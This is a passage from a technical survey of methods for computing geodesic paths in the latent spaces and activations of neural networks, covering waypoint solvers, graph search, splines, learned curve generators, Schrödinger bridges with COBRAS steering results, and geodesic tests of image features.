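The usual alternative is to adjust the whole path at once. Replace it with waypoints $x_0, \dots, x_K$, fix the two ends, and move the others until the path is as short as possible. In practice most researchers minimise the path energy, the integral of squared speed, because length alone does not determine where the waypoints should sit along the path. The average of the squared speed is never less than the square of the average speed, and the two are equal only at constant speed. The path with the lowest energy is therefore a shortest path travelled at a steady pace. With waypoints, the energy becomes

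$$E = K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(x_{k+1}-x_k)^\top\, G(x_k)\,(x_{k+1}-x_k).$$

The error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to $1/K$.

For a decoder $f$, there is no need to compute $G$, since each term is approximately the squared distance between two neighbouring decoded points:

$$E = K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\|f(x_{k+1})-f(x_k)\|^2.$$

Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues (2025), in *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds*, compare this to the elastic energy of a chain of springs. The gradient for one waypoint is

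$$-2K\,J(x_k)^\top\big(f(x_{k+1})-2f(x_k)+f(x_{k-1})\big).$$

The bracket is zero when the decoded waypoint lies midway between its neighbours, and multiplying by $J^\top$ keeps only the part of the mismatch that a small change of the code could reduce. Gradient descent therefore moves each decoded waypoint towards the midpoint of its neighbours, as far as the decoder's surface allows. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* used this method, starting from the straight line, and saved time by replacing $J^\top$ with the Jacobian of the encoder.

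The map of the Earth gives a small case with one movable waypoint. Take again the two places at 60° north that are 90 degrees of longitude apart, on a globe of radius 1. By symmetry the waypoint belongs at the middle longitude, so only its latitude $\varphi$ is unknown. The sum of the two squared distances is

$$S(\varphi) = 4 - \sqrt2\cos\varphi - 2\sqrt3\sin\varphi.$$

On the straight line across the map, the waypoint is at $\varphi = 60°$, where $S = 0.293$. The slope there is −0.507 per radian, so a descent step of 0.1 times the slope moves the waypoint 2.9 degrees north. After ten such steps, it is within a tenth of a degree of the minimum, which is exactly the midpoint of the great circle. At the minimum, $\tan\varphi = \sqrt6$, so the latitude is 67.8° north, and $S = 0.258$.

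Plain gradient descent needs many steps. L-BFGS, a common alternative, uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it take longer, better-aimed steps. Oozeer and colleagues use L-BFGS to move 49 waypoints in up to 200 iterations. Wurgaft and colleagues use it for the search in pullback steering, where they adjust activations in 32 dimensions.

### Freezing the metric

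Moving a waypoint changes the energy by changing both the steps on either side and the metric at the waypoint. Calculating the change in the metric takes a lot of computation because it involves the derivative of $G$. Oozeer and colleagues leave this change out. They recompute the Jacobian at every iteration but treat it as a constant when they calculate the gradient, and they describe this as the standard choice.

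Unfortunately, the omitted term can be what bends the path. Consider a density metric $G(x) = \lambda(x)\,I$, and write $\Delta_k = x_{k+1}-x_k$ and $\lambda_k = \lambda(x_k)$. If we hold every $\lambda_k$ constant and set the gradient of the energy to zero, we get

$$\lambda_{k-1}\Delta_{k-1} = \lambda_k\Delta_k$$

at each interior waypoint. So $\lambda_k\Delta_k$ is the same vector $c$ all along the path, and every step $\Delta_k = c/\lambda_k$ points in the same direction. Since the steps add up to $b-a$, the path is the straight line from $a$ to $b$. The metric affects only the spacing, with shorter steps where movement costs more. Recomputing $\lambda$ at each iteration doesn't help, because the same condition holds wherever the solver comes to rest. The path goes straight through an empty region, however expensive that region is.

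The full condition has an extra term:

$$\lambda_k\Delta_k - \lambda_{k-1}\Delta_{k-1} = \tfrac12\|\Delta_k\|^2\,\nabla\lambda(x_k).$$

During descent, this term pushes waypoints towards cheaper regions.

When $G$ is a matrix that varies in more than scale, the frozen condition is that $G(x_k)\Delta_k$ stays constant. The path can then bend, but not necessarily along the shortest route. On the map of the Earth, the entry of $G$ for northward steps is always 1, so the frozen condition makes all northward steps the same size. Between two places at the same latitude, these steps must add up to zero, so each one is zero and the path follows the parallel. The frozen solver therefore returns the 5,000 km route, while minimizing the energy without freezing gives the 4,600 km route.

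Oozeer and colleagues also minimise length, whereas most others minimise energy. With a frozen scalar metric, length is lowest when the step with the lowest $\lambda$ covers the whole distance and all the other steps shrink to zero. This may be why they have to limit the size of the gradient to stop their paths from collapsing. Their metric is not a scalar, so the straight-line result doesn't apply to it directly, but their paths may still differ from its true geodesics.

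Rygaard and Hauberg's algorithm, GEORCE, keeps the missing term at moderate cost. In each round it holds constant both the metric and the term $\nu_k$, the gradient of $\Delta_k^\top G(x)\Delta_k$ with respect to position. The conditions for a minimum then become linear:

$$2G(x_k)\Delta_k + \mu_k = 0, \qquad \mu_{k-1} = \mu_k + \nu_k.$$

The algorithm solves for all the steps at once, shortens the update if the full update would not lower the energy, and recomputes both quantities. Setting $\nu_k = 0$ would make every $\mu_k$ equal and give the frozen solution again.

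They tested GEORCE against Adam, a popular form of gradient descent, and BFGS, which resembles L-BFGS but stores more. On a 50-dimensional sphere with 100 steps, GEORCE took 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, Adam took 62 seconds and BFGS took about two hours. GEORCE also found the shortest path, with a length of 0.97, compared with 1.15 for Adam and 1.05 for BFGS. On a 1,000-dimensional sphere, using a graphics processor, GEORCE took 7 seconds and Adam took 19, and GEORCE's path was less than a third as long as Adam's. But each iteration of GEORCE inverts a matrix at every waypoint, so the computation per iteration grows with the cube of the dimension.

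### Local minima

All these optimisers adjust a path until no small change improves it, so the result depends on the initial path. On the weekday circle, a path from Monday to Thursday that initially goes through Sunday stays on that side and has a length of 3.59, compared with 2.69 for the path on the other side. Rygaard and Hauberg found the same on a torus, where the initial curve determined which way the path went around the hole. They recommend running the solver from several initial curves and keeping the shortest result.

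An optimizer can also get stuck on a straight initial path. In another of their tests, the surface is shaped like an egg tray, and the endpoints lie on a diagonal that divides it into mirror images. BFGS and Adam never left the initial curve, while GEORCE found a much shorter route around the bumps. BFGS and Adam probably got stuck because the pushes to either side cancel exactly on the diagonal. The pushes would also cancel for GEORCE in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors may have moved it off the diagonal. An optimizer can get stuck in the same way whenever a straight path runs through the centre of a symmetrical gap, and a small random nudge at the start should prevent this.

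### Shortest paths on a graph

A graph search avoids the dependence on a starting path. Stolberg-Larsen and Sommer (2021), in *Atlas Generative Models and Geodesic Interpolation*, describe the procedure for image models:

1. Encode a collection of data points and treat each code as a node.
2. Connect each node to its $k$ nearest neighbours in ordinary distance.
3. Give each connection a weight equal to its length under the chosen metric, measured along the straight segment.
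4. Add the two endpoints in the same way and search for the path with the smallest total weight.

Dijkstra's algorithm searches outwards from the start node. At each step it takes the unsettled node with the shortest known distance from the start and updates the distances of that node's neighbours. Stolberg-Larsen and Sommer use A*, a variant that also estimates the remaining distance and so usually visits fewer nodes. Both algorithms find the shortest path in the graph, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

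A graph can also connect separate latent spaces. A single flat latent space cannot faithfully represent data that lie on a closed surface such as a sphere, so some models use several overlapping spaces, each covering part of the surface. A straight line from one space to another has no meaning, but a path through the graph can cross between them where they overlap.

The quality of the path depends heavily on which centroids are connected. For example, suppose the seven weekday centroids are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and each connection is weighted by its straight-line length. If each centroid is connected to its two nearest neighbours, the connections form a ring, and the shortest path from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, with length 2.60. With four neighbours each, Monday connects directly to Wednesday, and a path that skips Tuesday has length 2.43.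 With six, Monday connects directly to Thursday, and the shortest path is a chord of length 1.95 that cuts through the empty middle of the circle.

One way to discourage such shortcuts is to use a metric that assigns greater length to paths through the gap, which raises the weight of any connection across it. The other is to square the lengths, which penalises long hops. The squared lengths then total 2.26 for the three short hops, 3.20 for the route that skips Tuesday, and 3.80 for the chord.

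Noise causes the opposite error, making paths too long. If points are 0.1 apart along a line but alternate between 0.05 to the left and 0.05 to the right, a path that visits all of them is 41% longer than the line. Wording may cause a further problem in language-model activations. Oozeer and colleagues' weekday data consist of 49 questions, each worded in 21 ways, so an activation's nearest neighbours might share its wording rather than its answer.

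To remove the zigzags, one can fit a smooth curve to the graph path and then minimise the curve's energy. According to Hartwig and colleagues, the code for *Latent Space Oddity* uses a smoothed graph path as its initial curve. This combines a graph's wide search with an optimiser's precision. Other researchers have used a regular grid of nodes instead of data points, but a grid with ten values per axis has 100 nodes in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions.

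### Paths along a spline

When the order of a concept's values is known, no search is necessary. For manifold steering, Wurgaft and colleagues fit a cubic spline through the centroids. Between neighbouring centroids, each coordinate is a cubic polynomial in $u$, the position along the curve, and the pieces join smoothly. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months but has two open ends for letters and ages. To steer, they read off the activation at 50 evenly spaced values of $u$.

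This takes almost no computation per pair, but it requires labels to calculate the centroids, an order in which to connect them, and a decision about whether the curve closes. A wrong order would still produce a smooth curve, so the method cannot detect the mistake. The path is undefined for an activation that is not on the curve. Because the spline passes through every centroid, errors in the centroids bend the path.

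On a curve, there is only one route between two points once the direction is settled, so the spline path is a geodesic of the curve, apart from its pace. This doesn't hold for concepts with two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues also study models that learn the layout of a grid from their prompt, for which they fit a thin-plate spline, the smoothest surface through the centroids. They again space the coordinates evenly, but on a curved surface this generally doesn't give the shortest path, for the same reason that a straight line on a map isn't the shortest route over the Earth.

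### Staying on a learned manifold

In October 2025 Hartwig and colleagues introduced a method that keeps waypoints on the manifold without labels or an order. It uses a projection $\Pi$, a function that sends any latent code to the nearest point on the manifold. The manifold is then the set of codes that the projection leaves in place, where

$$\zeta(z) = z - \Pi(z) = 0.$$

They learn the projection by denoising. They add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the codes of real examples and train a small network to recover the originals. The best possible answer is an average of the codes on the manifold, weighted towards those near the noisy input:

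$$\Pi_\sigma(y) = \frac{\int z\, f_\sigma(y-z)\,dz}{\int f_\sigma(y-z)\,dz},$$

where $f_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. On a curved manifold this average falls slightly inside the curve. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, it misses by about $\sigma^2/2$, or 0.005 when $\sigma = 0.1$. A smaller $\sigma$ is more accurate close to the manifold, but the network then sees few training examples further away and becomes unreliable there.

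The solver minimises the energy of the chain subject to $\zeta(x_k) = 0$ at every waypoint. Since the learned projection is inexact, the solver only has to make $\zeta$ small. It adds a penalty for leaving the manifold, then alternates between optimising the waypoints and adjusting the penalty. The initial path places half of the waypoints at the start and half at the end, so all of them are on the manifold, with one long jump between the halves. The energy squares the length of each step, so covering a distance $L$ in one of $K$ steps has energy $KL^2$, while $K$ equal steps have energy $L^2$. Minimising the energy therefore spreads the waypoints out along the manifold. The energy can use any measure of distance between neighbouring waypoints, including ordinary distance and the distance between decoded outputs.

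The same conditions allow extrapolation, which a graph search generally doesn't offer. In flat space, a path continues from two known points by repeating the last step, so that $x_{k+1} = 2x_k - x_{k-1}$. On a manifold with ordinary distance, the solver looks for a next point on the manifold and allows the step to change only in directions perpendicular to it. Errors accumulate along the path and can grow exponentially, especially where the manifold is saddle-shaped.

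Hartwig and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of data:

- **Body shapes.** They trained an autoencoder on three-dimensional human figures and excluded any in which parts of the body passed through each other. Geodesics avoided such collisions better than straight lines did, though slight ones remained. Away from collisions the two kinds of path looked similar.
- **Motion capture.** With about 52,000 recorded poses and a ten-dimensional latent space, straight lines produced shrunken shoulders and hips and intersecting limbs. Geodesics that measured distance between decoded poses looked realistic.
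- **Pictures of a rotating toy cow.** A geodesic took under two minutes, compared with three for an older density metric, whose paths showed some artefacts.
- **Poses with only a distance function.** Given a published network that measures how far a pose is from plausible ones, the solver could interpolate in 84 dimensions but not extrapolate, because that network does not indicate the direction perpendicular to the manifold.

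These comparisons are mostly selected examples judged by eye, and none involves a language model. They show that the method can work in spaces with tens of dimensions, but not how often it succeeds.

### Choosing a solver

The methods differ most in the information they require.

| Method | What it needs | Work for each pair | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | The metric and its derivatives | Repeated solution of the geodesic equation | Misses the endpoint after a poor first guess |
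| Optimising waypoints | A metric at every point | About 30 seconds with Oozeer and colleagues' learned metric | Local minima; wrong bends if the metric is frozen |
| Graph search | Many sample points and a rule for connecting them | One search, once the graph exists | Shortcuts through gaps; zigzags from noisy neighbours |
| Spline | Labelled centroids in a known order | Evaluating a formula | Wrong order; no path for points off the curve |
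| Learned projection | Many sample points and a distance between neighbours | About 2 seconds to 2 minutes, after training the projection | Poor projection far from the samples; local minima |

Waypoint optimisation spends most of its time computing Jacobians. With 200 iterations, 50 waypoints and eight output classes, the solver needs about 80,000 backward passes for a single path. With the exact output metric, each pass goes through part of the language model. A trained curve generator avoids the search and returns a path in about 50 milliseconds.

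If a computed path gives strange outputs, the metric may be unsuitable or the solver may have failed. One way to tell is to compare the path's length with that of another path, such as the spline, under the same metric. If the spline is shorter, the solver has missed the shortest path, and its result is little evidence about the metric.

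## What do bridge methods add?

Waypoint optimisation starts from scratch for every pair of endpoints, whereas several newer methods train a model once and reuse it. Many of these methods have "bridge" in their names, and the word refers to three different things. A curve generator is a neural network that takes two points and returns a curve between them. A flattening map transforms a space so that straight lines in the new space correspond to geodesics in the old one. A Schrödinger bridge is a random process that turns one cloud of points into another.

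| Method | Input | Output | Is the path a geodesic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve generator | A metric and many example pairs of endpoints | A curve between any two points | Approximately, if training succeeds |
| Flattening map | Many data points, and distances along the manifold between nearby ones | A straight line in a flat space, mapped back to the original space | Yes, if the map preserves those distances exactly |
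| Schrödinger bridge | Two distributions and a random reference process | A random process from one distribution to the other | No, except in the limit of no noise |

Much of this work comes from biology. Measuring which genes are active in a cell usually destroys the cell, so biologists who study development measure different cells each day and must infer how one stage turned into the next. Each cell's measurement is a vector with thousands of entries, and the mathematical problem is much the same as for activations.

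### Networks that draw the curve

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry-Aware Generative Autoencoders for Warped Riemannian Metric Learning and Generative Modeling*, begin with diffusion distances. They connect each data point to its neighbours, start a random walk from every point, and compare the walks' positions after a fixed number of steps. Two points on adjacent turns of a spiral may be close in ordinary distance, but walks from them mostly stay on their own turns, so their diffusion distance is large. A few stray connections between the turns make little difference, because few walks use them.

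An encoder $f$ then learns to place the points so that ordinary distances in its latent space match the diffusion distances $d_{ij}$. It minimises

$$\sum_{i<j} e^{-\zeta d_{ij}}\big(\|f(x_i)-f(x_j)\| - d_{ij}\big)^2,$$

where the exponential gives nearby pairs more weight. A decoder learns to rebuild the data at the same time. On simulated gene data, latent distances correlated with the true distances along the manifold at 0.65 for cells in clusters and 0.60 for cells along trajectories. An autoencoder trained only to rebuild the data reached 0.35 and 0.43.

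The encoder's Jacobian gives a pullback metric $J_f^\top J_f$ on the original space. Like a decoder's metric, it is reliable only near the training data. Sun and colleagues therefore give the encoder an extra coordinate, $\beta s(x)$, where $s$ is close to zero on the manifold and grows with distance from it. In one version, $s$ comes from a network that learns to tell real data from copies with added noise. The metric becomes

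$$J_f^\top J_f + \beta^2 J_s^\top J_s.$$

The weekday circle illustrates the effect. Use ordinary distance for the first term and let $s$ be the distance from a circle of radius 1. The extra coordinate turns the flat disc inside the circle into a cone-shaped hill of height $\beta$, and a path across the middle has to climb it. A geodesic on a cone is a straight line once the cone is unrolled. From this it follows that the shortest path from Monday to Thursday comes within

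$$\cos\!\big(77.1^\circ/\sqrt{1+\beta^2}\big)$$

of the centre. With $\beta = 0$ this is the chord, which comes within 0.22. The figure is 0.58 for $\beta = 1$, 0.91 for $\beta = 3$ and 0.99 for $\beta = 10$, the value in Sun and colleagues' experiments (though how much a given $\beta$ does depends on the units of $s$).

The extra coordinate lengthens a path when it leaves the manifold and again when it returns, whereas a density metric lengthens every step off the manifold. Suppose a path along the manifold has length $L$. A path that strays as far as $s_{\max}$ has a length of at least $2\beta s_{\max}$ from leaving and returning alone, so the shortest path cannot stray beyond $s = L/(2\beta)$. Sun and colleagues prove a bound that also shrinks as $1/\beta$, but they assume that $s$ differs between any two points at least in proportion to the distance between them. This can't hold for two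 points on the manifold, because $s$ is near zero at both.

To produce paths, they train a network $\gamma$ that bends the straight line:

$$c(x_0,x_1,t) = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1 + \big(1-(2t-1)^2\big)\,\gamma(x_0,x_1,t).$$

The factor before $\gamma$ is zero at both ends and 1 in the middle, so the curve joins the endpoints whatever the network outputs. Training lowers the curves' energy under the warped metric, averaged over many pairs of endpoints. After training, computing the curve for a new pair takes only one pass through the network per waypoint.

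They tested the generator on an ellipsoid, a hemisphere, a saddle and a torus, with various amounts of noise and in up to 15 dimensions. Adding the extra coordinate reduced the mean squared error in geodesic length from between 43 and 272, depending on the shape, to between 0.5 and 4.1. Dijkstra's algorithm on a graph of the data had errors between 1.9 and 5.0 and was more accurate than the generator only on the saddle. Except on the hemisphere, the differences between the two methods were small compared with the variation between cases. In a noisier test, the generator was significantly more accurate on every shape except the torus.

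Sun and colleagues also hid all the cells from one day of a real experiment and predicted them from the days before and after. In 50 dimensions, the distance between predicted and actual cells was 23.3 on one dataset and 19.7 on another, compared with 34.2 and 36.1 for the best earlier method. However, Sun and colleagues took the earlier results from published papers and did not rerun the methods.

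The generator has not yet worked well on language models. Oozeer and colleagues trained a version called GeodesicBridge on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, but in preliminary runs its curves strayed far from the chord and did not follow the metric. They attribute this to the length objective, which they say does too little to keep curves on the manifold, and they used waypoint optimisation for all their reported steering results. Their version replaces the extra coordinate with a separate penalty in the training loss for passing through regions where activations are rare, with a weight of 0.05 against 1 for length. The missing coordinate may explain the poor results, since the generator also did badly without it in Sun and colleagues' tests, but Oozeer and colleagues report that adding the network behind it did not help in pilot experiments.

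Silent directions may also be a cause. One of their encoders maps 64 activation coordinates to two latent ones, which leaves at least 62 silent directions at every point, and only the density penalty discourages a curve from bulging in them. The generated curve looks better behaved in their example pictures, where it runs between the chord and the spline, but these show only two principal components, so a bulge in the others would not be visible.

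A generator also has trouble with closed loops. On the circle of months, the shortest path from January switches direction around the circle as the endpoint moves past July. A neural network's output normally changes continuously with its input, so for some endpoints near July the generator has to return a curve that leaves the circle.

Training is worthwhile only when there are many pairs. Oozeer and colleagues' recipe uses 50,000 training steps with 64 pairs in each. The seven weekdays form 21 pairs, which their waypoint solver can finish in about ten minutes at 30 seconds each. The 91 ages in another of their tasks form 4,095 pairs, which would take the solver at least 34 hours.

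In biology, researchers must also choose the pairs, since nobody knows which early cell became which later one. *PACE* (2026) trains one network to approximate the lowest-cost path for every pair, and uses the costs of those paths to decide which cells to pair. At the start of training, the network's paths are nearly straight, so the pairing reflects only straight-line distance. It may match an early stem cell with a fully specialised one, and the network then has to learn a path across all of development. A researcher who steers a model from Monday to Thursday avoids this problem by choosing the pair directly.

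### Flattening the space

GeoBridge was made for single-cell data and, despite the similar name, works differently from GeodesicBridge. It trains an invertible neural network to map gene measurements to a space where cells develop along straight lines at constant speed. To interpolate between two cells, it maps both into this space, draws a straight line between them, and maps the points on that line back to gene measurements.

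The method relies on a theorem about local isometries, maps that preserve the distance between any two sufficiently close points. If an invertible smooth map between two manifolds is a local isometry, then a curve in one is a geodesic exactly when its image in the other is. This is because a curve and its image have the same length, so any small change that shortens one also shortens the other.

The map has to preserve distances along the data. If it preserved straight-line distances in all directions, it could only rotate, reflect or shift the whole space, and a straight path in the new space would map back to the straight line between the original points.

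GeoBridge's training loss has one term for straight, constant-speed motion and another for isometry. Without the isometry term, the interpolated cells still matched the data in the flat space, but they deviated substantially from the real cells when mapped back to gene measurements, most visibly on days 5 and 8. A check in the flat space alone would have missed this failure, so a straight path there is not evidence of a geodesic in the original space.

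They also tested GeoBridge on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, for which the true geodesics are known. The rank correlation between the true distances and GeoBridge's was 0.82 without noise and 0.46 at the highest noise level, though it did not fall steadily in between. The noiseless result is lower than one might hope, since a Swiss roll can be unrolled without distortion. This may be partly because the training data recorded position along the roll only as one of five time bins.

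Whether an exact flattening exists depends on the manifold. An open curve always has one, because we can label each point by its distance along the curve from one end. These labels lie on a straight line and preserve all distances along the curve, however twisted it is in the surrounding space.

No flat map of a sphere preserves all distances along its surface. On a sphere of radius 1, every point of the equator is 1.57 from the North Pole, and the equator is 6.28 long. A circle of radius 1.57 in a flat plane has a circumference of 9.87, so a flat map can't preserve both lengths. The mismatch shrinks quickly in smaller regions but doesn't disappear. For a circle 10 degrees from the pole, it is half a percent. Gauss proved that distances within a surface determine its Gaussian curvature, so a map that preserves the distances must preserve this curvature too. A plane has zero Gaussian curvature,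 so a concept with two coordinates can be flattened without changing distances only if its surface also has zero Gaussian curvature everywhere.

The weekday circle has no such curvature, but it is closed. An invertible continuous map sends a loop to a loop, so the weekdays would still form a loop in the new space, and a straight line between two of them would leave the loop. Cutting the circle between Sunday and Monday would let it lie along a line, but the path from Sunday to Monday would then run back through the other five days. Flattening works better for concepts that don't loop, such as ages or years.

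*Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) trains an autoencoder to have a flat latent space. An extra loss pushes the decoder's pullback metric towards the same multiple of the identity everywhere, which would make straight latent lines geodesics. In a simulation, the latent space became approximately flat, and the model recovered the parameters behind the data about as well as an ordinary variational autoencoder. If the data lie on an intrinsically curved surface, however, the model has to give up some flatness or some accuracy. The method also shapes the representation during training, whereas someone studying a finished language model has to work with fixed activations.

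### Schrödinger bridges

Erwin Schrödinger asked in the early 1930s what most probably happened to a cloud of diffusing particles if one knows its distribution at the start and at the end, and the end is not what diffusion would normally produce. In modern terms, let $Q$ be a reference process, a probability distribution over whole trajectories, such as Brownian motion. The Schrödinger bridge is the process closest to $Q$ that has the required start $p_-$ and end $p_+$:

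$$P^\star = \arg\min_P\, \text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_0 = p_-,\; P_1 = p_+.$$

The solution has a simple form. It multiplies the reference probability of each trajectory by one factor that depends on where the trajectory starts and another that depends on where it ends:

$$P^\star(\text{trajectory}) = \varphi(x_0,0)\,\psi(x_1,1)\,Q(\text{trajectory}).$$

The functions $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are called Schrödinger potentials. The reference process carries $\varphi$ forward in time and $\psi$ backward, which defines both at every moment between the start and the end. Roughly, $\varphi(x,t)$ measures how easily the process gets to $x$ from the starting distribution, and $\psi(x,t)$ measures how easily it gets from $x$ to the target.

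Because the factors depend only on the two endpoints, a bridge with a fixed start and end moves between them exactly as the reference $Q$ would. If $Q$ is Brownian motion, the path fluctuates randomly around the geodesic and converges to it as the noise shrinks to zero.

The reference process therefore plays the same role as the metric does for a geodesic. If a bridge connects a cloud of activations for Monday to one for Thursday, and the reference is Brownian motion in ordinary space, the trajectories will scatter around straight lines between the clouds. This setup includes no information about Tuesday or Wednesday. Making the trajectories follow the weekday curve would require a reference process that tends to stay near natural activations.

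### Steering with the Conditional Optimal Bridge

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, July 2026) applied this idea to language models. Its method, COBRAS, needs activations from examples of a desired behaviour, such as truthful answers, and from examples of the opposite. It also needs a held-out set of ordinary prompts from the same task. COBRAS fits the bridge once and then uses it to adjust each new activation.

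The method first scales all activations to length 1, then restores their original length after steering. In the four models studied, the lengths at a given layer varied by only 2.5% to 7.3% around their mean, so scaling loses little. The scaled activations lie on a sphere, and the reference process is Brownian motion on that sphere, starting from a uniformly random point.

With finitely many examples, the problem reduces to giving a probability to each pair of an undesired example $j$ and a desired example $i$. The reference gives a pair a weight of

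$$\exp\!\big(-d_{ji}^2/2\varepsilon\big),$$

where $d_{ji}$ is the angle between the two activations. The Sinkhorn algorithm then adjusts the weights until each example has its proper share. Suppose that there are two undesired examples, A and B, and two desired ones, C and D, and that the reference gives probabilities of 0.4 to AC, 0.3 to AD, 0.2 to BC and 0.1 to BD. Each example should have a total of 0.5. The algorithm multiplies both of A's pairs by 0.5/0.7 and both of B's by 0.5/0.3, does the same for C and D with their new totals, and repeats. The probabilities settle at 0.22, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.22, and the accumulated multipliers are the potentials.

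To get a direction for steering, Dalili and colleagues remove the randomness. The bridge drifts with velocity $\sigma^2\nabla\log\psi$, where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, and its density is proportional to $\varphi\psi$. A deterministic flow with the same density at every moment has the velocity

$$\sigma^2\nabla\log\psi - \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla\log(\varphi\psi) = \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla\log\frac{\psi}{\varphi}.$$

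COBRAS approximates this. At the current activation, it takes a weighted average of the directions towards the desired examples and subtracts a weighted average of the directions towards the undesired ones. The weights depend on the potentials and on how close each example is. If $\varepsilon$ is very large, all pairs have the same cost, the potentials become constant, and the direction is the one in which the ratio of the estimated density of desired activations to that of undesired ones rises fastest. Dalili and colleagues argue that many earlier steering methods implicitly follow this ratio.

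Two factors control the strength. One reduces it when the activation already points towards the desired behaviour. The other, the support gate, reduces it when the prompt is unlike the examples. Dalili and colleagues score each prompt's activation by its closeness to both sets of examples, weighted by the potentials, and find the fraction $r$ of the held-out prompts that have better support. The gate is

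$$g = \min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{1-r}{1-p}\Big).$$

With $p = 0.9$, for instance, steering has full strength for the best-supported 90% of prompts, half strength at $r = 0.95$, and none for a prompt with less support than every held-out prompt. The method computes the gate at the end of the prompt and uses the same value for the whole answer.

The activation then moves in several equal steps, each along a great circle, with the direction recomputed every time. Each step is a geodesic of the sphere, but the whole path generally isn't. The path stops after a set distance, not at a fixed endpoint. It also isn't a trajectory of the fitted bridge, because the steering rule drops the dependence on time and sets the speed separately. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't show that the practical rule is optimal. Even a true geodesic on this sphere would differ little from linear steering,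 because scaling each point of a chord to length 1 gives the same great-circle arc, traversed at an uneven speed.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, COBRAS had the highest combined score for truthful and informative answers in all four models:

| Model | Unsteered | Best earlier method | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1% | 40.0% | 40.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9% | 65.2% | 66.4% |
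| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 63.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 69.2% | 69.7% |

The lead over the best earlier method is clearly larger than the variation between runs only for Llama. In Mistral-7B, the share of truthful answers rose from 42% to 85%, but the share of informative ones fell from 95% to 80%. On a test of helpfulness scored by a reward model, the steered models beat their unsteered versions in 52% to 60% of comparisons. Toxicity fell by 41% to 54%, and in three of the models it was lower than with any other method. In Falcon-7B, an older method that adds a fixed vector reduced toxicity further but made the text far less fluent.

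Steering for truthfulness can damage unrelated abilities. Several earlier methods lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while COBRAS kept accuracy close to that of the unsteered models. This was mostly because of its gate. Dalili and colleagues built a simpler gate that uses only the distance to the nearest undesired examples, and applied it to COBRAS and three earlier methods in Llama 3.1 8B. All four then kept nearly their full accuracy on both tests, but their TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points. With this common gate, COBRAS scored 63.6% on TruthfulQA and the best of the others scored 61.7%, so the steering rule itself also seems to help a little.

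Replacing the sphere with flat geometry made COBRAS worse on both TruthfulQA and unrelated tasks. COBRAS slows text generation by 32% because it compares each activation with the stored examples at every step. Keeping a quarter of the examples and taking only two steps cut the slowdown to 7% but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points.

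## What do such paths reveal about image models?

Paths are easier to judge in image models than in language models because a person can look at each waypoint as a picture. If the path from a cat to a dog passes through a grey blur, anyone can see that something went wrong. Realistic pictures are harder to interpret because a good generator produces them along many different paths. Researchers therefore need other ways to check what a path means.

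### Testing a network's features

Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, used geodesics to test whether a recognition network represents simple movements as nearly straight paths. As an object slides across a picture, the pixel values trace a strongly curved path. If the network's features straighten it, later layers can separate the object's identity from its position with linear operations alone.

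One test is to take a picture and a shifted copy of it, and search for the sequence of pictures whose features follow the shortest path from one to the other. If the features turn the movement into a straight line, the sequence shows the object sliding. If the features are raw pixels, it shows a crossfade, with two half-transparent copies of the object in the middle. Features can also discard too much. For example, the features could be the strengths of the coarse and fine waves that make up a picture. These stay the same when the picture shifts, but they also stay the same when each wave shifts by a different amount, so the path goes through scrambled pictures. An older test, which generates pictures with the same features as a given one, detects features that discard too much but not features that discard too little.

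Many pictures can share the same features, which means many sequences tie for shortest in feature space. Hénaff and Simoncelli chose the one that is also shortest in pixel space. Their solver starts from a ten-step crossfade, minimises the path energy in feature space, and then shortens the path in pixel space as far as it can without lengthening it in feature space.

They tested VGG, a 16-layer network that was then among the best at recognising objects, on a shift of 8 pixels, a rotation of 4 degrees and an enlargement of 10%. It failed on all three, and the middle picture looked like a double exposure. They blamed max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block. Halving the resolution without blurring first creates false patterns, as when a finely striped shirt shimmers on television. They replaced the step with

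$$L_2(x) = \sqrt{g * x^2},$$

which squares the values, blurs them with a 6×6 window $g$, and takes the square root. The paths then closely followed the true movements. Depth mattered too. When they widened the blur in earlier layers so that each feature covered about as much of the picture as in the deeper layer, the earlier layers still produced worse paths.

Hénaff and Simoncelli judged the sequences by eye, but they could compare them with the right answer, since a computer can easily rotate a picture by 2 degrees. They also tried five frames from the film *Melancholia*. The repaired network recovered most of the camera's motion but moved the woven back of a chair the wrong way. This error comes partly from asking for the shortest path. If a pattern repeats every 12 pixels, moving it 4 pixels backwards gives the same picture as moving it 8 pixels forwards, and the backwards route is shorter.

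They argue that the test has an advantage over comparing distances between features, because an invertible linear map of the features changes those distances but keeps a straight path straight. In practice, this advantage holds only approximately, because often no sequence of pictures has features exactly on the straight line, and the best available path can then depend on the map. The idea of straightening later spread to neuroscience, and *GEOPHYS* (2026) cites studies of it in the perception of natural videos and in the primary visual cortex.

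### Explaining a classifier's decision

A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change to an input that would change a classifier's decision. For a picture $x^\star$ and a desired class $y'$, the usual recipe is to minimise

$$r(x^\star, x) + \lambda\,\ell(f(x), y'),$$

where $r$ is a distance and $\ell$ is large when the classifier $f$ does not predict $y'$. Unfortunately, the same recipe produces adversarial examples, which are altered pictures that fool the classifier without changing what they show. The choice of $r$ largely decides which of the two one gets.

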